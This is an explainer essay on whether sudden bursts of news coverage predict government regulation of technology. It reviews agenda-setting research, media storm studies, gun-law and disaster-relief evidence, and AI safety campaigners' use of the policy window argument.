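# Can bursts of media attention forecast when technology will be regulated?

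## What counts as a burst, a policy window and a regulation

News coverage of a technology can multiply within a few days after an accident, a scandal or the launch of a striking product. People who follow policy often take such a burst as a sign that regulation is coming. Political scientists have studied how attention relates to government action since the early 1970s, mostly in the United States and on domestic subjects like crime, poverty and pollution. Much of the vocabulary for discussing technology regulation comes from that work.

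If coverage of delivery drones has tripled since last week, what is the chance that the US government adopts a binding rule on them within a year? Nobody can answer without knowing how much coverage there was before, whether anyone in government has a rule ready, and which actions count as binding.

### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) gave the best-known account of how public interest in a problem rises and fades. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and thought most key domestic problems in America went through its five stages, nearly always in the same order.

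In the first, pre-problem stage, a bad condition already exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has barely noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this point than later. The second stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, draws public attention to the problem, and people expect government to solve it fairly quickly. In the third stage, they gradually learn that a solution would cost a great deal of money and take something away from people who benefit from the present arrangement, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people grow discouraged and others feel threatened or bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering its own second stage. The fifth, post-problem stage is a long period of less attention, with occasional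 revivals of interest. It differs from the first because the agencies and programs that government created during the second stage tend to survive. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created as part of the War on Poverty and outlasted the public's interest in poverty.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, generally those that have three features to some degree. First, only a minority suffers from the problem, usually less than 15 percent of the population. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is, which is why interest in the causes of the riots fell once riots were no longer on television every night. Many complaints about technology seem to fit the first two conditions, since a product usually harms far fewer people than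 like using it.

Downs did not say whether government acts before or after the public discovers the cost, which matters a good deal to a forecaster. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noticed this gap and looked for the cycle inside government. They counted 2,071 times that the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. Activity then fell, but not to its old level. In five areas, including defense, welfare and transportation, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. This is decent evidence that public concern and government activity move together over the long run, but it is little help with a one-year forecast because the study measured time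 in decades and counted changes to organizations rather than new rules.

### Agendas, streams and windows

Agenda setting is the process by which some subjects and not others get attention from the public, the media or government. The public agenda is the set of problems that ordinary people think important, the media agenda is the set of subjects that news outlets cover, and the government agenda is the set of subjects that officials are actively working on. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, measured all three from 1996 to 2006. They used Gallup's regular poll question about the most important problem facing the country for the public agenda, the front page of the *New York Times* for the media agenda, and congressional hearings for the government agenda.

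A burst is a movement on the media agenda only, which is easily confused with other agendas. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) recall in *A Failure to Communicate* that researchers doing quantitative policy studies in the early 1990s commonly assumed that the public cared about whatever the press covered. But drones could fill the front page for a week while most people still worried about prices and the aviation regulator kept working on a rule it had begun three years before.

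The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard explanation for why attention sometimes leads to a decision but usually does not. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), he built on the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon's 1984 version has three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that people have come to think need action. In the policy stream, specialists develop and discard possible solutions, often for years and often without a particular problem in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and the national mood.

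A policy window is a limited period in which a new rule has a much better chance of adoption than usual. In Kingdon's account, using one requires all three streams. Suppose a delivery drone brings down a small aircraft, which supplies a problem. If nobody has drafted workable limits on where drones may fly, officials have nothing to adopt, and the public may have lost interest by the time they write something. If a draft exists but the administration has promised not to burden the industry, officials won't adopt it. Even when all three streams are present, somebody has to join them, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They often start with a favorite solution and wait for a problem to attach it to. A window can also open in the politics stream, for instance after an election, with no accident and perhaps no burst of news.

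Kingdon's policy window framework gives a forecaster something to look for, since a draft rule or a stalled bill is often visible before the burst. But it provides no probabilities, and it is easy to reason in a circle by treating a law's passage as proof that the window was open. Kingdon himself gave the press little weight as a cause. Wolfe and colleagues note that the insiders he interviewed saw a limited role for it, mainly carrying messages among specialists already working on the subject.

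### Long stability and short jumps

Kingdon's streams explain single decisions. From 1993 onwards, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied the pattern of many decisions over time. They found that policy on most subjects hardly changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once, and they called this punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

Their explanation is that governments process information out of proportion to its strength. Walgrave and colleagues describe two mechanisms behind this, institutional friction and cascades. Friction arises because an institution can attend to only a limited number of issues at once and cannot hold a fraction of a hearing, so most of the time officials ignore new signals and carry on with old business. A cascade begins once a signal is strong enough to get through. Politicians then notice that they have neglected the subject,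 watch one another, and rush to take it up early.

For a long time, the evidence that governments respond disproportionately to outside signals was indirect. Researchers reasoned from the central limit theorem that these signals should be roughly normally distributed. Changes in government attention instead include a great many tiny ones and a few enormous ones, so the researchers concluded that the distortion must arise inside government. Walgrave and colleagues objected that nobody had measured the incoming signal separately. They used news coverage as that signal and found that an extra story is associated with a larger increase in congressional hearings during an exceptional surge in coverage than at other times.

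Friction is stronger at some stages of policymaking than at others. To get a hearing, a member of Congress has to persuade one committee chair and find a date, and committees held 15,435 hearings in the eleven years of that study, about 1,400 a year. A statute needs majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature. Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson found in 2009 that institutions at the end of the policy process respond less to the public's priorities than those near the beginning. If that is right, bursts should lead to hearings quickly and often, but rarely to statutes. A forecaster can therefore infer little about statutes from seeing many bursts lead to hearings.

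### The media storm test

"Burst" is a loose word for any sudden, large rise in coverage. "Media storm" has a stricter meaning, which Walgrave and colleagues took from earlier work by three of the four of them. Coverage of a subject has to satisfy all of these conditions:

- it rises by at least 150 percent on the previous week, that is, to two and a half times the old level;
- it takes up at least 20 percent of the front page;
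- it stays exceptional for at least a week.

Coverage of drones in the opening example tripled, a rise of 200 percent, so it meets the first criterion. The second is much harder to meet. In the *New York Times* data, an entire domestic policy area, such as health or transportation, took up about 3 percent of front-page stories in an average month. Even if drones alone had started at that level, which would be remarkable, tripling would bring them to 9 percent, less than half of what the criterion requires. Only 112 surges qualified between 1996 and 2006, about ten a year, and only 61 of those happened on US soil, including Hurricane Katrina and the Columbine school shooting. Most bursts of technology news probably come nowhere near qualifying, so findings about media storms may not apply to them.

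Walgrave and colleagues admit that the thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary", and they did not test others. *Reap the Wild Wind* (2024), a computational study of large news archives, still lists the lack of a clear way to measure these outbursts as one reason researchers understand them poorly. The front page of one newspaper was a reasonable stand-in for American news in 2000 but is a weaker one now.

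### Why one event becomes a storm and a similar one does not

Amber Boydstun, a political scientist at the University of California, Davis, studied media storms with Jill Laufer, Dallas Card and Noah Smith in the 2026 book *Catching Fire in the News*, which UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* summarizes. They listed 81 likely storms and checked each against five national newspapers. They kept the 150 percent rise and the one-week minimum but replaced the front-page share with a requirement of at least 100 articles in the first week. Seventy-five events passed. For 43 of these, they found a close counterpart that had not become a storm and compared the two.

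Every storm had high levels of three ingredients, and every counterpart was weak in at least one. "Heat" is the newsworthiness of the event, including whether pictures or recordings exist. "Fuel" is the background that makes it resonate, such as recent coverage of something similar. "Oxygen" is free space in the news, plus attention from politicians, celebrities or protesters. The researchers had to judge these levels by hand, though they wrote rules for doing so. For example, *Catching Fire in the News Triangle Coding Protocols* (2025) counts the news agenda as crowded if a rival storm has at least 2,000 articles that month, is less than three months old and is still running at two thirds of its peak.

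The two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max are the clearest pair of cases for technology. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. The newspapers printed 45 articles in the following week. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed with 157 people aboard, and the newspapers printed 351 articles. The deaths of American passengers contributed to the increase, but the larger reason was that a second crash of the same new model suggested a design fault. Three days after the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft, so a binding order quickly followed a burst of coverage. But the evidence of a fault gave reporters good reason to write and the regulator good reason to act, so the sequence alone does not show that the coverage influenced the regulator.

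The method is weak because the team rated the ingredients after sorting the events into storms and non-storms. Knowing that an event became a storm makes it easy to find plenty of fuel for it. Boydstun and her co-authors conclude that storms are largely unpredictable and do not offer the model as a predictor. A forecast of regulation can therefore usually start only once the burst has begun. The conditions for a storm also change. UC Davis reports that oxygen has become scarce for any story since January 2025 because one major event has followed another. The killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti by federal agents in Minneapolis did become a storm, but news outlets quickly moved on.

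### Which government actions count

People can casually use "regulation" to mean anything from a senator's speech to an act of Congress. The table lists the main US federal actions, roughly from easiest to hardest to complete.

| Action | Who has to agree | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | A committee chair | Nobody, as far as the technology goes |
| Introduced bill | One member of Congress | Nobody |
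| Enforcement case | An agency or prosecutor, and a court if the company fights | The company in question |
| Executive order or agency rule | The president, or the agency's leadership, usually after public comment | Mostly federal agencies (order); everyone the rule covers (rule) |
| Statute | Both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber over a veto | Everyone the law covers |

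The order is not strict. A member can introduce a bill in an afternoon, while a hearing takes some weeks to arrange. An enforcement case uses powers an agency already has, so it may come quickly where a new rule would take years. The important distinction is between the second row and the third. Binding action means a statute, a regulation, an enforceable order or an enforcement case. An executive order counts only if it contains an enforceable requirement.

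Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on how the predicted outcome is defined. After the Columbine shooting in 1999, the Senate passed a bill for stricter background checks on gun buyers, but the House did not. A forecast of "action in Congress" could have counted as correct, while a forecast of a background-check law would have been a false alarm, meaning a burst without the forecast action in the stated period.

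A useful forecast names an event, a deadline and a probability. For example, it might give a 15 percent chance that the Federal Aviation Administration will publish a final rule on delivery drones by December 5, 2027. A series of such forecasts can be checked, because about fifteen in every hundred forecasts at that level should come true. "Drone regulation is coming" can never be proved wrong, because it has no deadline. The 15 percent is only an illustration, and a real forecast would start from the base rate, which is how often such rules appear in a year regardless of the news. The series also has to include the misses, where government acted and no burst came first. Newark, New Jersey, had lead in its drinking water, as Flint, Michigan, did, but it never had Flint's media storm. It still replaced most of its lead pipes by 2021, years before Flint finished. Boydstun and her co-authors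 suspect that Newark officials moved quickly because they had watched what happened in Flint, which would make their action a late effect of Flint's media storm.

Researchers disagree about how a burst should change a forecast. One view is that a burst opens a policy window by pushing officials to act sooner, which makes a rule more likely. Another is that reporters mostly follow what government is already doing, so a burst adds little information for anyone who has been watching the agencies and committees. A third is that heavy attention brings in opponents and makes quiet compromise harder, so a burst can delay or prevent a rule.

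## The case that news bursts open policy windows

Proponents of this view think officials act on some problems because the news suddenly fills with them. If the same facts had come out slowly, officials would have acted later or not at all. This can happen even when the reporting is accurate, as long as officials respond to the speed and volume of coverage as well as to the seriousness of the problem. Forecasters could then learn something from a burst of coverage that they could not learn from studying the problem alone.

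### How a burst could lead to action

News bursts open policy windows through the combination of friction and cascades that Walgrave and colleagues describe. Officials ignore most signals, so a moderate rise in coverage, say from two stories a month to four, usually changes nothing.

People find it hard to keep a subject out of mind when stories about it are prominent, frequent and recent, as they are during a burst. Officials start to act once attention passes some threshold, although nobody knows where that threshold lies for a particular subject.

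Once the cascade begins, politicians soon pay more attention to one another than to the news that started it. The political scientists Wood and Doan described something similar among ordinary citizens. Many people may privately find a practice such as sexual harassment unacceptable but keep quiet until they think others will speak up too. When enough people speak up, opinion seems to change overnight, although private views may have changed very little.

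For somebody with a draft rule in a drawer, the rush is the moment when colleagues will finally read it.

### Front pages and hearings

If this account is right, an extra news story should matter more during a storm than at other times, and Walgrave and colleagues found this pattern in congressional hearings. They sorted 31,034 front-page stories and the hearings of the same years into 16 domestic topics and calculated each topic's monthly share of both. They tested whether a topic's average share of the front page over the previous three months predicted its share of hearings in the current month, and whether the relationship was stronger after one of the 61 domestic storms. They also accounted for earlier hearings on the topic, public concern in Gallup's polls and how much a few big stories were crowding out the rest.

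Without a storm, a one-point rise in a topic's percentage share of the front page was associated with a 0.26-point rise in its share of hearings. With one month of storm coverage in the previous three, the associated rise was about 0.39 points. Congress held about 117 hearings a month, so a ten-point rise in coverage was associated with about three extra hearings a month without a storm and four to five extra after one. Ten points is a very large rise for a topic that normally has 3 percent of the front page.

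The size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers' separate estimates for the two situations were 0.20 without a storm and 0.68 with one, a ratio of more than three rather than one and a half. Because storms are rare, even that gap was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

In the main model, each story has a larger effect after a storm, but the model also subtracts 2.4 points from a topic's share of hearings for each month of storm coverage. The larger effect makes up for this only when the topic has averaged at least about 18 percent of the front page for three months. Below that level, the model predicts fewer hearings after a storm than after the same amount of coverage without one. This may be partly an artifact, since storms and heavy coverage usually occur together and are hard to separate statistically. Still, the result is weaker than the claim that crossing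 a threshold sets off a rush of hearings.

Hearings could also influence coverage, because a hearing is itself news. To check, the researchers used a Granger test, which measures whether the past of one series improves a forecast of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. Past coverage helped to predict hearings, and past hearings helped to predict coverage. The test statistic was larger from media to hearings (5.98 against 3.87), and the researchers concluded that this influence was stronger. The difference is reasonable but weak support for that conclusion, because the statistic measures how strong the evidence is for a relationship in at least one topic, not how large the influence is. The test also cannot rule out a common cause, such as a hurricane that produces stories the same day and hearings some weeks later, even if no member of Congress reads the stories. Walgrave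 and colleagues accept this and treat the news as a source of information about events rather than as an independent force.

The most important number for a forecaster is the R-squared within topics, which was only about 0.05. This means the whole model, including past hearings, explained about 5 percent of the variation over time in a topic's share of hearings. Its typical error would be less than 3 percent smaller than the error from guessing the topic's average every month. Without the extra effect of storms, the R-squared was 0.04, so storms added about one percentage point. The model did much better at telling busy topics from quiet ones, with an R-squared of 0.75, but a forecaster can do that from base rates. Coverage could still have a real effect, since hearings have many other causes, but it is a poor guide to next month's schedule.

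It is also unclear how much the findings apply to technology. About half of the 61 storms were about elections or scandals in the executive branch, and none was about a new consumer product. The storms closest to technology were about the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and the New York blackout of 2003.

### Are hearings too cheap to matter?

The main objection to this evidence is that hearings are easy to arrange and don't bind anyone. A legislator who wants to look busy may prefer holding one to the slower work of writing a law. If news bursts produce only hearings, they create opportunities to discuss a technology but not to regulate it.

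Walgrave and colleagues chose hearings because they show what Congress takes seriously, and a subject that nobody in Congress takes seriously is unlikely to become law. They also expect statutes to respond more unevenly than hearings, because greater friction would lead Congress to ignore a subject for longer and then make a bigger change. They did not test this, and it would not help a forecaster much if hardly any bursts were strong enough to lead to a statute. A better answer to the objection has to come from studies of what governments did apart from holding hearings.

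*Media Storms* (Hardy, 2016) reports a study by Hardy and Julie Sevenans that compared 36 storms in the Flemish news between 2001 and 2008 with 36 randomly chosen stories that had not become storms. They left out news about elections and government crises because it is political from the start. They searched the records of the Belgian federal parliament's plenary sessions for reactions to each story, generally from its start until a month after it ended.

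| Reaction in parliament | After storms | After other stories |
|---|---|---|
| Any reaction | 78% | 39% |
| Statement by a member | 39% | 22% |
| Statement by the prime minister | 39% | 3% |
| Parliamentary question | 50% | 25% |
| Bill | 14% | 0% |

Part of the difference is due to volume, since storms had about twice as many front-page stories as the others. After Hardy adjusted for this, storms still drew more statements from the prime minister, but there was no longer clear evidence that they drew more questions. She could not make the same adjustment for bills, because none of the ordinary stories led to one.

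The 14 percent for bills comes from only five storms, and Hardy examined how each bill came about. Two of the bills were new. After the airline Sabena went bankrupt in 2001, the government proposed a fund for employees who had lost their jobs, and during the banking crisis of 2008 it proposed measures to protect financial stability. The other three storms advanced plans that already existed. In May 2006, parliament voted for stricter gun rules eight days after a racist double murder in Antwerp. The governing parties had agreed on the change in 2003, and the justice committee happened to be meeting about it on the day of the murder. A month earlier, attackers in Brussels had killed a boy who would not hand over his MP3 player, and the government responded with a child protection bill that it had already written. The bill for a federal food agency, which politicians promoted during the foot-and-mouth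 outbreak of 2001, dated from a food scandal two years before.

These three cases fit Kingdon's account very well. In each, the solution already existed, and the burst of media attention gave politicians an occasion to put it forward. This suggests that a finished draft matters at least as much for forecasting as the burst does. Someone who knew about the Belgian gun proposal could have said what parliament was likely to pass, and the murder then changed when it was likely to pass it.

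The same figures look much less impressive as a record of forecasts. Anyone who had predicted a bill after every storm would have been wrong 31 times out of 36. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 30 percent, and a bill is not yet a binding action. Hardy's search may have missed bills that took longer to write, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of coverage, because the storms included far more serious events than the average ordinary story. A banking crisis would have forced the government to act even if newspapers had covered it less. Hardy recognizes this problem and suggests comparing each storm with the most similar event that did not become one.

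### When other news gets in the way

Another solution is to find coverage that rises or falls for reasons unrelated to the problem. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) did this with 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The US government gave relief after 19 percent of them, and American network television covered about 10 percent.

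In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine shooting, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting extensively but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US relief. A storm of about the same size had hit India a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

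Because two storms are weak evidence, Eisensee and Strömberg looked for the same pattern in the whole set of disasters. They used the Olympic Games as one measure of competing news, because the Games take up a great deal of airtime but don't affect how deadly a foreign disaster is. Their other measure was how many minutes a typical news broadcast gave to its top three items. When there was more competing news, disasters were less likely to get on television and less likely to get relief. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one at an ordinary time to have the same chance of relief. A disaster during the busiest news periods needed about six times as many deaths as one during the quietest.

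This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of hearings and bills provide. The result held when the researchers excluded the Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which matters because the Olympics could distract officials as well as reporters, particularly when the Games are politically charged. The result for competing news in general also held when they excluded the periods with the most such news, although those estimates were less precise.

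News coverage affected relief much more for some disasters than for others. Some disasters are so terrible that relief is certain, and others are too small to get it, regardless of coverage. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage is unlikely to raise the chance of relief by more than about 16 percentage points. But for disasters that get on television only when there is little other news, they estimate an increase of around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. If the same is true of regulation, a burst of coverage should matter most for rules that officials are already close to adopting and hardly at all for rules with overwhelming support or opposition.

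However, disaster relief is an unusually easy decision. For most of the period, an ambassador's declaration released up to $25,000, and there was no industry to fight it. Adopting a technology rule takes much longer and usually leaves someone worse off. Most of the disasters that reached television were in the news on only one day, so the study effectively compares some coverage with none. It shows that news can change what a government does, but not that a burst of coverage has a distinct effect.

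### More laws, but in which direction?

Gun policy is a harder test because it has organized opponents and requires legislation. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty US states between 1990 and 2014. They compared the change in legislative activity in states that had just had a mass shooting with the change in other states over the same years. They counted a shooting if it killed at least four people, including at least three who were not relatives or romantic partners of the gunman. Nobody can predict which year a state will have such a shooting, so the timing is close to random.

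Luca and colleagues found that legislators introduced about 15 percent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting, or 2.4 more in an average state. Each additional death was associated with a further rise of about 2 percent. Mass shootings caused only 0.13 percent of gun deaths, yet by a rough estimate, each death in one had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides. The threshold theory predicts this kind of disproportion. News coverage probably contributes to it, since an additional hour of gun news on the evening broadcasts was associated with 13 percent more bills. But the deadliest shootings also get the most coverage, so the study could not separate the effect of the news from the effect of the deaths.

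The increase was smaller for laws than for bills. States enacted about 9 percent more gun laws after a mass shooting, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Republican-controlled legislatures passed more than twice as many laws loosening gun restrictions as they otherwise would have. There was no significant change under Democratic control, and no significant overall increase in laws tightening restrictions. Luca and colleagues found more tightening after shootings with at least ten deaths, but they had only eleven cases.

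Republican legislators often argue that armed citizens can stop an attacker, and in Republican states they had the majority to act on that belief after a mass shooting. After the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, for instance, Florida allowed teachers to carry guns in schools.

The figures on direction need some caution. Luca and colleagues hired two readers per law to judge from a summary whether it tightened or loosened restrictions. The readers often disagreed, so only 37 percent of the laws went into this part of the analysis. Counting laws also treats minor and major changes as equal. Even so, the study is probably the best evidence that sudden events can lead to new laws. It also shows that "more regulation" is a risky forecast, because attention made legislatures more active but the party in charge largely determined what they did.

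### Accidents that break a deadlock

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". The term is Kingdon's, and Thomas Birkland later made it more precise. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) restates Birkland's definition, which covers events that are sudden and fairly rare, that cause or reveal harm to a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. COVID-19 does not really qualify because it spread over weeks and experts had long expected a pandemic.

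In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is the clearest example supporting the policy window view. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for years, and the accident led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed the rules on preventing and cleaning up spills. The attacks of September 11, 2001, also changed aviation security around the world.

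But these cases are famous because a law followed. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect one will have, and DeLeo and colleagues note that many disasters do not lead governments to consider new action. They also cite research on flooding suggesting that a single event seldom opens a policy window and that several similar events over time are more likely to. A rush of attention can also make agreement harder on very divisive subjects. The political scientist Michelle Wolfe has found that media coverage tends to slow bills down.

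### How AI safety advocates use the argument

In 2026, some campaigners for AI safety rules applied the same reasoning to new models. They argued that the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had opened a brief window of attention, and urged others to act before it closed. A powerful new model meets part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since it appears suddenly and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. However, the harm it reveals is mostly in the future, and officials may disagree about what that harm is.

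An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos, had made some officials take cyberattacks more seriously. But by the campaigners' account, few became more worried about humans losing control of AI, and some suspected the whole thing was hype. The campaigners concluded that a shocking event leads to rules only if officials already understand what it means and have a specific measure to adopt. So they wanted advocates to get to know officials and prepare proposals in advance, rather than wait for an AI disaster.

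The Belgian cases support this advice, since three of the five bills were plans politicians had made before the storm. But the claim that a window has opened is too vague to be a forecast, because if no rule follows, campaigners can say that officials were not ready. They would need to set a deadline, name the measure and explain why the people in power would want it. A government that sees safety rules as a burden could use a burst of AI news to weaken them, much as Republican legislatures loosened gun laws after mass shootings.

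## The case that news follows what government is already doing

Skeptics think bursts of news about a technology usually result from government activity that is already under way. Congress announces its hearings in advance, courts set dates for arguments, and US agencies publish lists of the rules they plan to finish. Reporters plan their work around these dates, so coverage of a subject tends to rise shortly before government acts on it. Such a burst would often come before a rule without helping to cause it. A forecaster who had already read the agency's list would learn little from the burst.

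### What Kingdon's insiders told him

Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transportation policy. They could name only a few cases in which the press had put a problem on the government's agenda. He concluded that "the media report what is going on in government, by and large" (quoted in Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006, *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*). He thought that reporters drop a subject too quickly to affect a process that takes years, and that they prefer spectacular stories, which tend to come near the end of policymaking. If he was right, many bursts have a very short lead time, the time between the start of the burst and the government action it is supposed to forecast. Jack Walker's 1977 study of three safety laws passed by the US Senate had similarly found that *New York Times* coverage followed the Senate's work on them rather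 than leading it.

Interviews with insiders are probably biased towards this answer, since people who have spent years on a subject may not like to credit a newspaper for their success. Wolfe and colleagues also think Kingdon overlooked how coverage can direct a whole institution's attention to some issues rather than others. A congressional aide might truthfully say that no article influenced the text of a bill, even if the committee took up the subject because its chair kept reading about it.

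### Why the studies disagree

In 2006, Walgrave and Van Aelst reviewed 19 statistical studies of media influence on politicians. By their later count in *Minimal or Massive* (2011), eight of the studies had found considerable influence, four had found some, and seven had found little or none.

Walgrave and Van Aelst attributed much of this disagreement to differences in what researchers measured, especially what they counted as government action. Every study that found strong effects had measured symbolic action, such as a president's speeches and press briefings, which are partly aimed at reporters. Studies of legislation or spending found much weaker effects, and one study of budgets found no link with coverage.

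Walgrave and Van Aelst explained the difference by what politicians want from the news. Politicians treat coverage as a sign, accurate or not, of what voters care about, and they want voters to see them respond. They have to respond before reporters move on, and a senator can issue a statement the same afternoon. The researchers therefore expected fast reactions to be mostly symbolic and substantive ones to be mostly slow, because few officials can make a sweeping decision at short notice.

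This theory was preliminary and they did not test it, but it fits the cases so far quite well. An ambassador could release disaster relief on their own authority, and the Federal Aviation Administration could ground the 737 Max without waiting for Congress. When a burst of coverage begins, it is therefore worth checking whether a single official or agency already has the power to act.

Walgrave and Van Aelst expected coverage to have more influence on subjects that people cannot observe for themselves, and on new ones where politicians have not yet taken a position. Technology often meets both conditions, so Kingdon's finding may not fully apply to it. Legislators don't notice a flaw in a recommendation algorithm the way they notice rising prices at the supermarket, for example. But Walgrave and Van Aelst also expected little action where several bodies share responsibility, which is common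 in technology too.

Results also vary by outlet. Larry Bartels found in 1996 that the *New York Times* influenced Congress only indirectly, through ABC News, so a study of one newspaper can miss part of the process. In the weeks before an election, the parties mostly set the news agenda. In Australia, they generated almost 85 percent of campaign stories. A burst of coverage about a technology just before an election may therefore reflect little more than what the candidates chose to discuss.

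### Three obstacles to calling coverage a cause

Researchers usually compare government action in one period with coverage in the period before it. In *One concept, many interpretations*, Sevenans explains why finding earlier coverage isn't enough to show that it made a difference.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Xian and colleagues of English-language news articles about generative AI, most of them American. Coverage spiked around major AI breakthroughs and policy debates, and stories about regulation and security increased at the same times. If a legislature adopted a rule on chatbots a month after one of these spikes, the coverage may have been following a policy debate that was already under way.

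The first possibility is that news coverage and government action share a cause, as when a hurricane leads to both news stories and hearings. Similarly, officials can try a striking new chatbot themselves, whether or not they read about it. Researchers can account for some outside causes, such as the number of accidents, but Sevenans points out that officials also hear from lobbyists and constituents in ways that nobody records.

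Influence can also run in both directions, since a debate about chatbot rules makes news just as a hearing does. Wolfe and colleagues describe a cycle in US crime policy in the mid-1980s, when rising crime led to more coverage and more policymaking, and each encouraged the other even after crime stopped rising. Van Aelst (2014) notes in *Media, political agendas and public policy* that most research nevertheless examines only one direction.

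The third obstacle is anticipation. A legislator who plans to introduce a chatbot bill may brief reporters two weeks beforehand. The stories then appear before the bill, and a statistical model would treat the bill as a response to them, although the legislator's plan produced both. Researchers can rarely check for this because journalists protect their sources. Sevenans cites one study, by Van Aelst and Vliegenthart, that examined who had started the coverage behind political initiatives and found that it was usually someone other than the journalists.

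Politicians don't start every technology debate, though. Bruinsma and colleagues collected 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians only 14. Opinion pages differ from news coverage, but this debate doesn't seem to have followed the government's plans. It was also a poor guide to what the Swedish parliament would do, since parliament stayed fairly quiet about AI and the binding rules came from the European Union.

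### When a by-product can still forecast

News coverage can be good evidence that regulation is coming soon, even if it does not cause the regulation. But it adds nothing for a forecaster who already knows the government's schedule.

The same is true of a burst that comes from the policy calendar. Suppose an agency had a decision on a technology scheduled in 20 of 100 quarters, adopted a rule in 10 of those, and never adopted one without scheduling it first. Reporters covered 10 of the scheduled decisions heavily, without knowing which would lead to a rule, and another eight bursts of coverage had unrelated causes.

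| Type of quarter | Number of quarters | Rules adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Decision scheduled, burst | 10 | 5 |
| Decision scheduled, no burst | 10 | 5 |
| Nothing scheduled, burst | 8 | 0 |
| Nothing scheduled, no burst | 72 | 0 |

Someone who ignores the calendar starts with a 10 percent chance of a rule, the base rate. After a burst, that chance is 5 in 18, or about 28 percent, so the news is very useful to this person. Someone who knows that a decision is scheduled puts the chance at 50 percent with or without a burst.

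Real calendars are less dependable than this, because agencies miss their target dates and committees postpone votes. News can therefore help even a well-informed forecaster, for instance by reporting that an important senator has dropped an objection. But the number of articles is a much cruder signal than a story's content, since one short article may contain all of that information.

### What historians credit for new policies

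The skeptics' best evidence on binding action comes from policy history. *Artists of the Possible* (Grossmann, 2014) pooled 268 books and articles on 14 areas of US policy over 60 years. Together, the historians identified 790 significant policy changes. Most were acts of Congress, and the rest were executive orders, agency rules and court decisions.

Grossmann's own summary, *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities* (2014), reports that for half of these changes, no historian credited media coverage, public opinion, elections or events. When historians did credit such factors, they most often cited wars and recessions rather than sudden shocks, and they usually credited a compromise or coalition inside government as well.

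The executive branch, especially the president, came first in Grossmann's ranking of causes. Interest groups, deals in Congress and earlier laws with built-in deadlines were also common. Historians mentioned even research findings more often than public opinion. In technology, they credited business more often than advocacy groups. A forecaster might therefore learn more from finding out which rules companies will accept than from following the news.

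Grossmann also compared policy changes directly with media attention and found that government was no more likely to act on an issue when the news covered it more. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, coverage of gun control stayed high for much longer than after other shootings. President Obama repeatedly pressed Congress to act, but it passed no major gun law, so a forecast based on that coverage would have been wrong. Anyone relying on the news would also have missed student loan reform, which Obama signed at the same time as the Affordable Care Act. Grossmann thinks the reform benefited from getting so little public attention.

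The historical evidence has limits, some of which Grossmann acknowledges in *Who has a say in Washington* (2014). He counted credit only for changes that happened, so the histories cannot show how often coverage helped to stop one. Historians may also share biases, since a memo or a vote count leaves a clearer trace in an archive than a front page's effect on a committee chair. And in the other half of the cases, at least one historian credited the public, the media or an event. The direct comparison avoids some of these problems and found no average relationship, but that could still be true if coverage helps some proposals and hurts others.

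### Evidence that coverage often comes first

Later research on what politicians talk about is less favorable to the skeptics. *Do the media set the parliamentary agenda?* (Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues, 2016) compared 97,634 parliamentary questions in seven European countries with the news, mainly newspaper front pages, over periods between 1995 and 2011. Coverage influenced questions more than the reverse. Opposition parties reacted most, since they can use bad news against the government.

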